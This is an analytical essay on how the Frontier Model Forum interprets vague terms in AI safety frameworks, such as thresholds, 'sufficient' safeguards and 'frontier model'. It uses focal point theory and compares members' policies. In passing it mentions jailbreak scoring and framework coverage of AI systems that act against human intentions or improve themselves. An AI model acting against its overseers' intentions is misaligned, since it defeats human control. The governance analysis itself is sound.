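# The Frontier Model Forum as an Interpreter of AI Safety Terms

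## The Forum, its members and its publications

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation that six large AI developers fund and oversee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them set it up in 2023 to work on the safety and security of "frontier" AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It publishes short issue briefs, each on one question or term, and longer technical reports on how its members manage severe risks in practice. Nobody has to follow these documents, but they are of interest because the members use the same vocabulary when they publicly promise to keep dangerous models under control.

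Much of what those promises require depends on adjectives. A developer promises to add protections once a model gives attackers "significant" help, or to release a model once its safeguards are "sufficient", but rarely states how much help is significant or what a sufficient safeguard would have to withstand. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report on testing models for dangerous abilities, contains the usual formula, in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose "intolerable levels of risk in the absence of sufficient safeguards". Ten months later, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still included which safeguards are sufficient among the judgements that firms had to make.

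Newer promises have the same problem. On 30 September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". As with "sufficient", the firm that made the promise is the first to decide what counts as "robust".

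### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Developers make most of these promises in a safety framework, a published policy in which they name the severe risks they test for and say what they will do when a model reaches certain limits. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The Forum now calls these policies "frontier AI frameworks".

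The mechanism makes safeguards conditional on test results. Suppose a developer decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be too dangerous to release as it stands. The developer records that ability as a threshold and tests each new model against it, for instance by comparing how often novices succeed at a simulation of the task with and without the model. If a model falls short of the threshold, the developer proceeds as usual. If a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards, judges whether they reduce the risk enough, and holds the model back if they do not. The developer must therefore judge how much help is too much and how far the risk must fall. If it has not decided these points beforehand, it can decide them after seeing the results.

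At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists all six of the Forum's members and ten other companies, including Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

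AGORA's database of AI policy documents includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It has eight numbered commitments. Signatories agree to assess risks over the life of a model, set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds, and say what they will do if a model crosses one. They promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. The other commitments cover continued investment in these methods, internal accountability, public transparency and the role of outsiders.

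The signatories do not define "severe", "adequately" or "intolerable". They may express a threshold as a capability, as an estimate of risk, or in terms of safeguards, deployment context or "other relevant risk factors", as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. The signatories had a respectable reason for this loose wording, since they described the science as still evolving, and they reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change in public. But the wording left each company to decide what its own promise meant, unless somebody could get the companies to agree on an interpretation.

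In Commitment V, signatories agree to "take into account emerging best practice", but the text does not specify who decides what best practice is. This leaves room for a body like the Forum to help define it. Identifying best practices is the first item in the Forum's mission. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, said in the UK government release that the Forum looked forward to working with industry, government and scientists "to turn the commitments into practice".

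The Forum did some of that work in November 2024, in the Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief that divides a safety framework into five parts:

- identifying risks
- setting thresholds
- assessing models against them
- mitigating the risks
- governing the whole process inside the firm

The brief's footnotes tie each part to particular Seoul commitments, so it is fairly openly an interpretation of the Seoul text. In places it is narrower than that text. The signatories had written "severe risks", while the Forum asked for analysis of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks. It mentioned increasingly autonomous systems as a possible addition but found no broad consensus on them. The Forum's wording is more precise, but it leaves many conceivable severe risks out of the required analysis.

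The stopping rule changed as well. The Forum has firms commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" when a model has crossed a threshold without effective safeguards, and its summary table lists a pause in development "or deployment to the public". The Seoul commitment was not limited to public deployment. A firm that let only its own staff use an under-protected model could plausibly claim to follow the Forum's wording, but would find it much harder to claim that it followed the Seoul wording. However, the Forum called the brief a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and acknowledged that other approaches might also satisfy the commitments.

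Signatories complied unevenly with the basic duty to publish a framework. By 7 February 2025 the UK government had added more organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed 12 major developers with published frameworks. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were not on the list. All six of the Forum's member firms had published a framework by February 2026.

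### Founding, mandates and membership

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they gave it four objectives: safety research, best practices, collaboration with policymakers and others, and support for applications of AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection. The applications have since dropped out. The Forum now lists three mandates:

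1. to identify best practices and support the development of standards
2. to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security
3. to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information

Its attention goes mainly to weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyber threats.

The documents that define terms belong to the first mandate, but the second is relevant to them too, because a threshold is of little use without a test that shows when a model has reached it. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropies support, gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The Forum began managing the fund directly after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. One grantee, SecureBio, built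 the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on how well a model can troubleshoot practical virus research. Under the third mandate, the member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, one day before the Seoul announcement. According to the Forum, they had shown that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of safety work. No other company seems to have joined since. A June 2025 copy of the Forum's *Membership* page lists the same six companies, the board in the December 2025 annual report has one representative from each, and the Forum's news list as of September 2026 has no later admission.

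In late 2026, members began to organise in other combinations. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that three of the Forum's founders planned a separate standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave its tentative name and reported that it is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are not part of the reported plan. The White House signatories are another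 grouping, which includes Nvidia and xAI but not Amazon or Microsoft. If the new authority opens, the Forum will no longer be the only place where these firms work out together what adequate testing means.

### What the Forum publishes

As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, 5 technical reports, 5 public comments, a research update on nuclear security, and one piece of testimony, given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. All 5 comments answered requests or drafts from the US government. The Forum states that it does not lobby.

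The Forum's first brief, *What is Red Teaming?*, came out in October 2023 and already focused on defining a term. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Most of the documents on the vocabulary of safety frameworks followed between July 2024 and August 2025. The six briefs from 2026 mostly cover newer problems, such as AI agent security and adversarial distillation.

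The Forum is more open about its ambitions in the technical reports than in the briefs. When it introduced the series in April 2025, it noted growing agreement on the broad structure of frameworks and "significant variation in how they are implemented". It argued that harmonising practice would create "clear, consistent expectations for what constitutes adequate safety and security practices". The Forum plainly wants "adequate" to have a shared meaning and intends its reports to help supply one, though this falls short of claiming authority over the word.

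The Forum discloses only part of how it produces its documents. Three biology briefs drew on meetings of an expert working group that included biosafety specialists from inside and outside the Forum. The brief on components drew on the Seoul text, the member firms' published frameworks and expert input. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also drew on experts from inside and outside the Forum. On its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, the Forum promises "careful review" before publication but does not name the reviewers or describe what happens when member firms disagree.

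The Forum's evidence comes largely from its members. In its report on capability assessments, the Forum explains that "developer practices" refers primarily to those of its member firms, and in the same sentence it calls the result a "field-wide perspective". Six firms, even large ones, are a weak basis for that claim. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) states that deciding acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse". Yet the Forum's account of how it prepares documents on frameworks mentions researchers and policymakers but no stage at which the public can comment.

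The table lists the main documents on thresholds, evaluations and safeguards. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) applies the idea of a threshold to biological weapons, and its *Frontier Mitigations* covers safeguards, which the Forum usually calls mitigations.

| Term | Document | Type and date | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* | Issue brief, February 2025 | The job that limits do in a framework |
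| Threshold | *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* | Issue brief, May 2025 | Kinds of threshold; a core limit for biology |
| Threshold | *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* | Technical report, June 2025 | How member firms set limits |
| Evaluation | *Frontier Capability Assessments* | Technical report, April 2025 | Ways to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities |
| Safeguard | *Frontier Mitigations* | Technical report, June 2025 | A definition and five families of protective measure |
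| Threshold and safeguard | *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks* | Technical report, February 2026 | Both terms as they apply to cyberattacks |

Several more briefs sort evaluations and biological safeguards into types, and a technical report of August 2025 deals with assessments by third parties.

### A first example: "frontier AI model"

The Forum has also had to define the term in its own name twice. In the launch statement that Google published in 2023, the founders reserved the term "frontier models" for large, versatile systems that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the best one. The Seoul signatories avoided the problem by writing "match or exceed".

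The Forum now defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". In a hypothetical case, model A is the best available when it is widely deployed in January 2025, and a better model, B, follows in June 2025. In March 2026 another company releases model C, which is better than A but worse than B. Only A has been widely deployed for a year by then, so C counts as a frontier model until June 2026, when B reaches twelve months. C would not qualify under the Seoul definition, because it never matches the most advanced model. The Forum says it chose the broader definition to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

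The twelve-month rule makes the definition much less vague by specifying which models a newcomer has to beat, but it does not specify how to compare them. The Forum allows the comparison to rest on "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments", and a model can easily lead on one and trail on another. It is also unclear whether release to a limited set of customers counts as "widely deployed" and so starts the twelve-month period. The Forum adopted the definition "for purposes related to its membership", so a developer that used it to decide which models its safety framework covers would be using it for a purpose the Forum did not write it for.

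## When an unofficial document settles what a term means

Suppose several developers used the Forum's membership definition of a frontier model to decide which models their safety frameworks cover, and auditors and journalists then held them to it. In practice, the definition would settle what "frontier model" means in those frameworks. It would have become a de facto interpretation, which is a reading of an unclear term that others follow though nobody requires them to.

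A document gives a reading of a term, in this sense, if it rules in or out at least one case that the original wording left open. A developer follows that reading if it applies the term differently because of it, so a developer that already used the term that way is not following the reading. Because the definition depends on what people do with a text, a text can gain or lose the status even if its wording stays the same.

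Several other kinds of text are easy to confuse with this one. The table's five hypothetical examples show how each kind might address a promise to release a model only with "sufficient" safeguards.

| Kind of text | Example | Why anyone would heed it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of practice | "Four of six developers pay outsiders to attack their safeguards for two weeks." | It is accurate |
| Recommendation | "Developers should pay outsiders to attack their safeguards for two weeks." | It is good advice |
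| Technical standard | A numbered test procedure with a pass mark, which a standards body has formally adopted | A customer, contract or regulator asks for it |
| Binding ruling | A court finds that one developer's safeguard was not sufficient | The law compels it |
| De facto interpretation | "A safeguard is sufficient if outsiders fail to break it in two weeks." | Others already read the promise this way |

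A developer that ignores a recommendation may be unwise, but it has not broken its promise. But if people accept that a sufficient safeguard is one that survives two weeks of attack, a developer that releases a model whose safeguard failed on day three has broken its promise, at least according to those who accept that definition. A court's ruling is stronger because it binds the developer even if the whole industry thinks the court was wrong.

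The Forum places its own work among the weaker kinds of unofficial document. The mandates in its *Our mission* don't include the power to rule on what anyone's promise means. It called its June 2025 report on thresholds a "survey". On its workstream page, it goes slightly further and says it will provide "guidance" on implementing frameworks. These labels don't settle the matter, because a survey can become an interpretation if enough people use it as one.

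### How a text without legal force guides conduct

Lawyers call texts that shape conduct without binding anyone "soft law". Game theory offers one explanation of how they work. *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) starts from coordination problems, in which people need to make matching choices and may care little which match they reach. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, and speakers need to give words the same meaning. A solution can settle such a problem just by standing out. The economist Thomas Schelling called these solutions focal points. When he asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York without having arranged it, more than half chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon.

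An outsider can create a focal point just by naming one of the options. In one experiment that McAdams cites, pairs of players who had to choose the same one of three options succeeded 40% of the time unaided and 98% of the time after the experimenters suggested one. Each player needed only to expect that the other had heard the suggestion and would act on it, even if neither thought the speaker wise or legitimate.

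Developers are seldom indifferent between meanings, but the mechanism can survive some conflict of interest. Take two firms that must decide how long a safeguard has to withstand attack before it counts as "sufficient". Firm A prefers two weeks and firm B prefers ten, but both would rather share a meaning than have customers distrust the word. In McAdams's numbers for this sort of game, a firm gets 2 if both settle on its favourite, 1 if both settle on the other's, and 0 if they differ. If neither can tell what the other will do, the equilibrium is for each to pick its own favourite two times in three. They then match only 4/9 of the time:

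(2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9

Each firm gets its own favourite in half of those matches and its rival's in the other half, so its expected payoff is (2/9 × 2) + (2/9 × 1) = 2/3. If the Forum publishes "ten weeks" and each firm expects the other to follow it, B gets 2 and A gets 1, so even A, whose favourite was not chosen, gets more than the 2/3 it could expect before.

People are less likely to follow a suggestion that always favors the same side. In another experiment, players could split ten points 7–3, 5–5 or 3–7. More than half ignored the experimenters' recommendation and stayed with 5–5 when it was the same unequal split every time, but everyone eventually followed the recommendations when they alternated which side got more. Other members would presumably stop following the Forum's definitions if these always suited the same member.

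Some disputes over meaning are problems of cooperation, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. McAdams accepts that these, unlike coordination problems, may still need sanctions. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, by McAdams and Janice Nadler, repeats the condition that the parties must have some common incentive to coordinate. Agreeing on names for different kinds of test probably meets that condition. Agreeing on a strict meaning of "sufficient" may not, because each firm could prefer that its rivals adopt the strict meaning while it keeps a looser one. The Forum itself warned that measuring risk against a fixed historical standard could "handicap development" if other developers carried on with weaker safeguards. If McAdams is right, the Forum's vocabulary should spread easily, but its strict limits should not unless somebody punishes firms for departing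 from them.

McAdams also explains how an adjudicator with no power of enforcement can resolve ambiguity. People who agree that possessors keep their property can still fight over a stray animal because it is unclear who possesses it. An adjudicator who looks into the facts and announces an answer can stop the fight, since each side now expects the other to act on the announcement. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* applies this argument to unclear concepts as well as unclear facts, which brings it close to the interpretation of a promise. The historical example is medieval Iceland, where for several hundred years courts gave judgments but no official enforced them. The winner's relatives did so instead, and a judgment made it easier to rally them.

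The comparison makes the Forum seem more independent than it is. McAdams suggests that disputants turn to a third party partly because each would read the evidence in its own favour. The Forum may be a tolerable third party in a dispute between Google and OpenAI, but it is not a third party in a dispute between its members and the public, because the members run it.

Some scholars doubt that unenforced statements matter this much, even when a state makes them. Nadler (2017) compares McAdams's view with that of the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who argues that when law changes people's decisions, it almost always does so through coercion. If Schauer is right about statutes, an issue brief from a trade-funded non-profit is unlikely to change decisions on its own. The experiments found an effect without coercion, but they used simple games with small stakes and clearly labelled options.

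Private rules have nonetheless governed whole industries. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises a study of three private bodies, based on surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. The International Accounting Standards Board writes rules for company accounts in more than a hundred countries. The other two, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, produce 85% of international standards for manufactured goods. In such fields, a single organisation is often the obvious and largely uncontested rule-maker, so its standard becomes the global rule.

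The Forum lacks two of the advantages that Büthe and Mattli describe. Governments have written deference to private international standards into the World Trade Organization treaty and many national laws. The Seoul signatories agreed to take best practice and international standards into account, but they did not name the Forum or any other body as the source of either. The Forum may also soon compete with a separate standards authority that three of its founders plan. McAdams's theory suggests that this matters because a message works as a focal point when it stands out, and two industry bodies with different definitions of "adequate testing" could leave firms as uncertain as before.

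### Four tests

Whether a Forum document works as an interpretation depends on four things:

1. The Forum addresses an unclear term, meaning one that informed readers could apply to the same facts with different results.
2. It chooses among the possible readings and so excludes at least one.
3. Others follow the choice.
4. An outsider can use the chosen reading to judge a developer's conduct.

The tests of ambiguity, choice and uptake come from the definition of a de facto interpretation. Outside use is an additional test, included because safety frameworks are meant to let the public check whether firms keep their word. If six firms shared a precise private understanding of "sufficient" and followed it faithfully, the public would be no better able to tell whether any of them had done so.

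It is usually easiest to establish that a term is ambiguous. In a May 2026 brief, for instance, the Frontier Model Forum observed that people use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, and set out to separate them. The requirement that a document choose one reading is harder to meet, because a document can list four readings and explain the merits of each without ruling any out. The simplest check is to look for a developer that could have claimed to keep its promise before the document came out but could not afterwards.

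When the Forum reports what its members' frameworks have in common, the frameworks will naturally agree with the report. That agreement shows that the Forum read them correctly, but it is easy to mistake for uptake. Evidence of uptake would be a developer changing its wording after the report was published, or a lawmaker, auditor or non-member adopting the Forum's meaning.

One way to test whether a document settles a term for outsiders is to give two competent strangers the document and the same public facts about a model, then ask each whether the developer kept its promise. If they often disagree, the document has not settled much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a system for scoring jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways around a model's safeguards. The Forum plans a similar test of this system, to see whether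 different assessors reach similar ratings, and has invited public comments until 21 December 2026.

### Three hard cases

The Forum often writes in a register between reporting and advising, and three of its statements are difficult to place.

In its February 2025 brief on thresholds, the Forum reported that capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, were the type "most commonly used" in safety frameworks. That statement describes common practice, but the Forum also mildly recommended these thresholds, calling them an "effective compromise" between limits on estimated risk, which are hard to measure, and limits on computing power, which are a poor guide to danger. It didn't rule out other kinds of threshold, and a developer that used one would still have kept its Seoul promise. The Forum also left open how to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders gain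 little from what it said.

A year later, in its report on cyber risks, the Forum listed "capability thresholds" among the core components that frameworks include "in line with" the Seoul commitments. The signatories had also allowed several other kinds of threshold. The phrase may only be shorthand, but a common practice can become part of a definition this way. A reader who knew only the 2026 report could easily conclude that the Seoul text requires capability thresholds.

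The second statement comes from the Forum's May 2025 biosafety brief, which advises firms to use "cumulative evaluation evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. This advice is about method, but it has a small effect on interpretation, because a firm that declared its model safe after a single test could no longer say that it had assessed the model as current best practice suggests. The advice settles very little else. If three out of five tests point to danger, a firm can call the total evidence sufficient or insufficient, and the Forum concedes that the right combination of evidence remains unclear.

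In the same brief, the Forum claims an "emerging consensus" on a biosafety threshold, which concerns models that significantly help non-experts create biological threats. On its face this too is a description, but it comes closest of the three to an interpretation, because the Forum chose the core limit from several dangers that firms might have put first. McAdams's theory would also predict that such a statement influences behaviour, since each firm can learn from it what the others are likely to do. For now it is best called a candidate, because the Forum drew the consensus largely from its members' existing frameworks, so their agreement does not count as uptake, and an outsider still has to guess how much help is "significant".

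### The argument for an industry interpreter

Someone has to give these terms a usable meaning, and the case for leaving that to a body like the Forum rests on three premises. Each has some merit, but each is also compatible with a mixed body in which developers advise and others decide. The case therefore depends on showing that developers would interpret promises better than a mixed body would, not just that they would be useful to it.

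The premise about knowledge is that developers understand the models, the tests and the ways safeguards fail better than anyone else. Büthe and Mattli found that governments hand rule-making to private bodies partly because regulators often lack the expertise and resources for complex, urgent tasks. Expertise may also make an interpreter more persuasive. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) had people play a game in which each side wants the other to back down but both lose badly if neither does. A suggestion from a random mechanical process influenced the players' choices. A human speaker's suggestion had significantly more influence than the random one only when the experimenters had chosen the speaker on merit.

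The best objection is that much of what needs interpreting is not technical. An expert can measure whether a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task from 10% to 25%. Whether the public should accept that increase is a question about values, and a developer's engineers have no special standing to answer it. The Forum largely agrees. Its February 2025 brief says that setting limits on risk involves "normative tradeoffs" and should follow a discussion among many stakeholders. Büthe and Mattli warn that private rule-making is highly political even though its participants use technical language. In *The New Global Rulers*, they write that influence goes to those who can supply timely information and speak with a single voice. An association of six developers is well placed to do both.

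A second premise is that shared terms make firms' promises comparable. If one firm's "significant" is another firm's "moderate", nobody can tell which has made the stronger promise. The Frontier Model Forum argued in April 2025 that harmonised practice would allow "meaningful comparisons" between developers' assurances. This argument is true but incomplete, and such comparisons would help honest firms as well as their critics.

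But firms can agree on a bad meaning as easily as a good one. Schelling's example is the white line dividing a road, which can be well off-centre before drivers on the narrow side find it worth ignoring. Those drivers can at least refuse to follow the line. The people who would suffer from a lenient definition of "sufficient" aren't the ones choosing a definition, so they can't push firms towards a stricter one by refusing to follow it. A shared definition could also end any competition among firms to be stricter than the rest.

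The remaining premise is that the Forum can define terms faster than official bodies can. It published its account of what a safety framework should contain less than six months after the Seoul summit. Official processes can take far longer or fail, as the Trump administration's draft executive order on federal oversight did. On this view, a provisional meaning now is more useful than an official one that arrives after the models have changed.

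However, the Forum has not been quick to define the hardest terms. In May 2025 it wrote that it "may be useful" to agree on what counts as significant uplift. Sixteen months later, its list of publications contained no title devoted to the question. Settling a term quickly also has a drawback, because the definition can be hard to replace. McAdams points out that an established convention is itself a focal point. If everybody already drives on the right, an unenforced announcement to drive on the left will probably change nothing. Similarly, an official body that later offers a better definition may need the power to punish firms before any of them will switch to it.

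## What the Forum means by a threshold

In its February 2025 issue brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum defined them as "predefined notions of risk" that show when a developer must do more to avoid an unacceptable outcome. The word "predefined" is important because setting limits early keeps a developer from moving them after the tests and gives it time to prepare. Safeguards against biological weapons or serious cyberattacks can take a long time to build. The word "notions" is much looser, since a notion of risk could be a number or a vague worry, and the Forum went on to describe four quite different kinds of threshold.

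### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold depends on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. A firm might, for example, examine every model that takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The firm knows this figure before it tests the model, and more computation has so far tended to produce more capable models. But algorithms improve, and developers can now get dangerous abilities from less computation than people once expected. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small, dangerous model while making evaluators examine many large, harmless ones. The Forum recommends it only as a first filter.

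A risk threshold limits the estimated harm itself, usually by combining its probability with its size. Aviation regulators set such limits, including an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have long records of how aircraft fail. Suppose an AI developer accepted at most one chance in 100,000 per year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. If one expert put the chance at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, they would disagree about whether to release the model, and the developer would have no accident record to check their estimates against. The Forum thinks that risk thresholds have the most direct link to what happens to society, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

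A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. The Forum's example is a model that gives clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for this ability before release, but the test gives them little information about who will use the model or in what circumstances.

To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer starts from a disaster and works backwards to the ways a model could help cause it. The Forum cites Meta's framework for this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of Meta's cases, in which the outcome is a fully automated break-in at a company whose computers have all the latest security updates. In the threat scenario, an attacker uses the model to hold the company to ransom or steal its secrets, for far less than such services cost on the black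 market. The warning sign is that a model can solve complex hacking exercises as well as a professional. Meta then asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, so a model that only matches existing tools would not count.

The Forum called capability thresholds a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds because both have drawbacks. It suggested that outcome-based thresholds could also be a good compromise. The Forum reported that by January 2026, five of its six members had capability thresholds for cyberattacks and Meta had outcome-based ones.

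The compromise makes sense as a matter of measurement, but a developer that uses a capability threshold still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Forum defines such a threshold as an ability that may pose "unacceptable levels of risk" without safeguards, so a firm needs some idea of what is unacceptable before it can choose a threshold, though it doesn't have to publish that idea. Stelling and colleagues, mostly researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that no developer stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity.

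The brief also left open how to use different kinds of threshold together. A year later, the Forum tentatively suggested that a developer could use a compute threshold to pick out models for attention, then compare each with a reference model to see whether its capabilities had changed materially. The Forum still listed how to tell when a model has crossed a threshold as an open problem.

### Two steps and six vocabularies

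In its June 2025 technical report, the Frontier Model Forum described two thresholds that most frameworks use in sequence. A model reaches the first, an enabling capability threshold, when it could enable extreme harm if released without added safeguards. The developer then assesses the risk more closely and strengthens its safeguards. It uses the second, an acceptable deployment threshold, to decide whether the model may be released or trained further with those safeguards in place. The Forum argues that this "if-then" structure stops developers from starting work on safeguards too early or too late.

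Before this distinction, a reader could take "the model crossed a threshold" to mean either that the developer had to stop or only that it had to add protection. In the Forum's terms, the developer can still go ahead with a model that reaches the first threshold, but not with one that fails the second.

The Forum then sorted its members' own vocabulary under the two headings.

| Member firm | First step | Second step |
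|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" |
| Anthropic | "Capability Thresholds" | A "Safeguards Assessment" confirms that safeguards are adequate |
| Google | "Critical Capability Levels" | The Forum quotes no wording |
| Meta | Capabilities "essential" to a threat scenario | The risk is "Moderate", "High" or "Critical" for the planned kind of release |
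| Microsoft | "Capability Thresholds" | Measures "effectively reduce potential harms" |
| OpenAI | "Capability Thresholds" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" |

The terms for the first step fit together fairly well. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for instance, defines a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", which is close to the Forum's definition. Meta's framework is harder to match because it starts from outcomes, so the Forum had to pick out the abilities that Meta's scenarios depend on.

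The firms' wordings for the second step differ in substance. OpenAI asks how much risk remains, while Microsoft asks whether its measures reduce the harm, which they could do even if a great deal of harm remained. Amazon gives the example of stopping malicious users from reliably accessing the dangerous ability. Meta considers the form of release, so the same model might be acceptable as a closed service but not as a download. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed the firm to deploy a model past a threshold once it had put "Required Safeguards" in place and carried out a follow-up assessment.

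These are short phrases from long policies, and some firms explain theirs further. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI promises not to deploy its most capable models until it has built safeguards that meet this standard, and describes the kinds it expects to need. A critic still called the standard "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and could not tell what level of assurance would be enough.

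Stelling and colleagues' scores help explain how both can be right. OpenAI says its safeguards against misuse should resist attempts to get around them, detect harmful use and restrict access to trusted users. It scored 75% for describing these goals, the highest mark of the 12 developers. But neither OpenAI nor any other developer scored above 10% for setting a measurable limit on what is good enough, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around the safeguards.

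The second step is therefore a threshold only in a loose sense. By the Forum's definition, a developer sets a threshold in advance. A developer that promises "appropriate" mitigation has committed in advance to making a judgement, but has not set the limit.

Two members have also changed their tests since the Forum collected these phrases. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic's original policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards and committed the firm to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the firm publishes regular risk reports explaining whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". This is a different kind of test, because a firm could accept a large remaining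 risk if it expected large enough benefits. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September 2025 that its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The Forum had published no newer general document on thresholds by September 2026, so its table of equivalents is in effect out of date.

Grouping these tests under one heading therefore gives them a common purpose but not a common meaning. A reader can learn from the Forum's term that each firm should make a second decision before it releases a dangerous model. The reader has to go to each firm's policy to learn what that decision is about, and often won't find out what would make the answer no.

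### Which risks qualify

Developers apply this procedure only to some dangers. In the same June 2025 report, the Forum wrote that safety frameworks are "especially valuable" for risks with four features:

- The model adds to the danger, and is not just an equally good alternative to tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
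- The harm could be instantaneous or impossible to reverse.

The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard figure for severity, but mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's definition, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, requires death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and injured nobody would be severe by the Forum's figure but not by OpenAI's.

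The features closely resemble criteria that OpenAI had adopted two months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if its dangers are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The Forum left out "measurable" and did not make its features compulsory, so it can more easily include a risk that is hard to test for.

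The Forum also found an emerging consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last covers AI systems that act against human intentions or that rapidly improve themselves, for example by automating AI research. Its inclusion was a change from November 2024, when the Forum had found no broad consensus on autonomous systems. But the Forum claimed only that each member's framework covered "two or more" of the three domains, so a firm could ignore one and still belong to the consensus. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's table of thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but had no threshold for cyberattacks.

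Persuasion is the most disputed omission. OpenAI removed it from the risks its framework covers in April 2025, saying it did not meet the criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". In another posting of the review, he traced the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable to Meta, and argued that a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He conceded that being able to deal with a harm after it begins is a good reason to leave it out. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would notice large-scale manipulation in time to undo it, which the Forum does not discuss.

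The Forum's own members also differ on which risks they cover. Google DeepMind was the only one of the 12 developers to cover all four domains that Stelling and colleagues recommended: weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Stelling and colleagues also criticised OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria without explaining why the excluded risks did not meet them.

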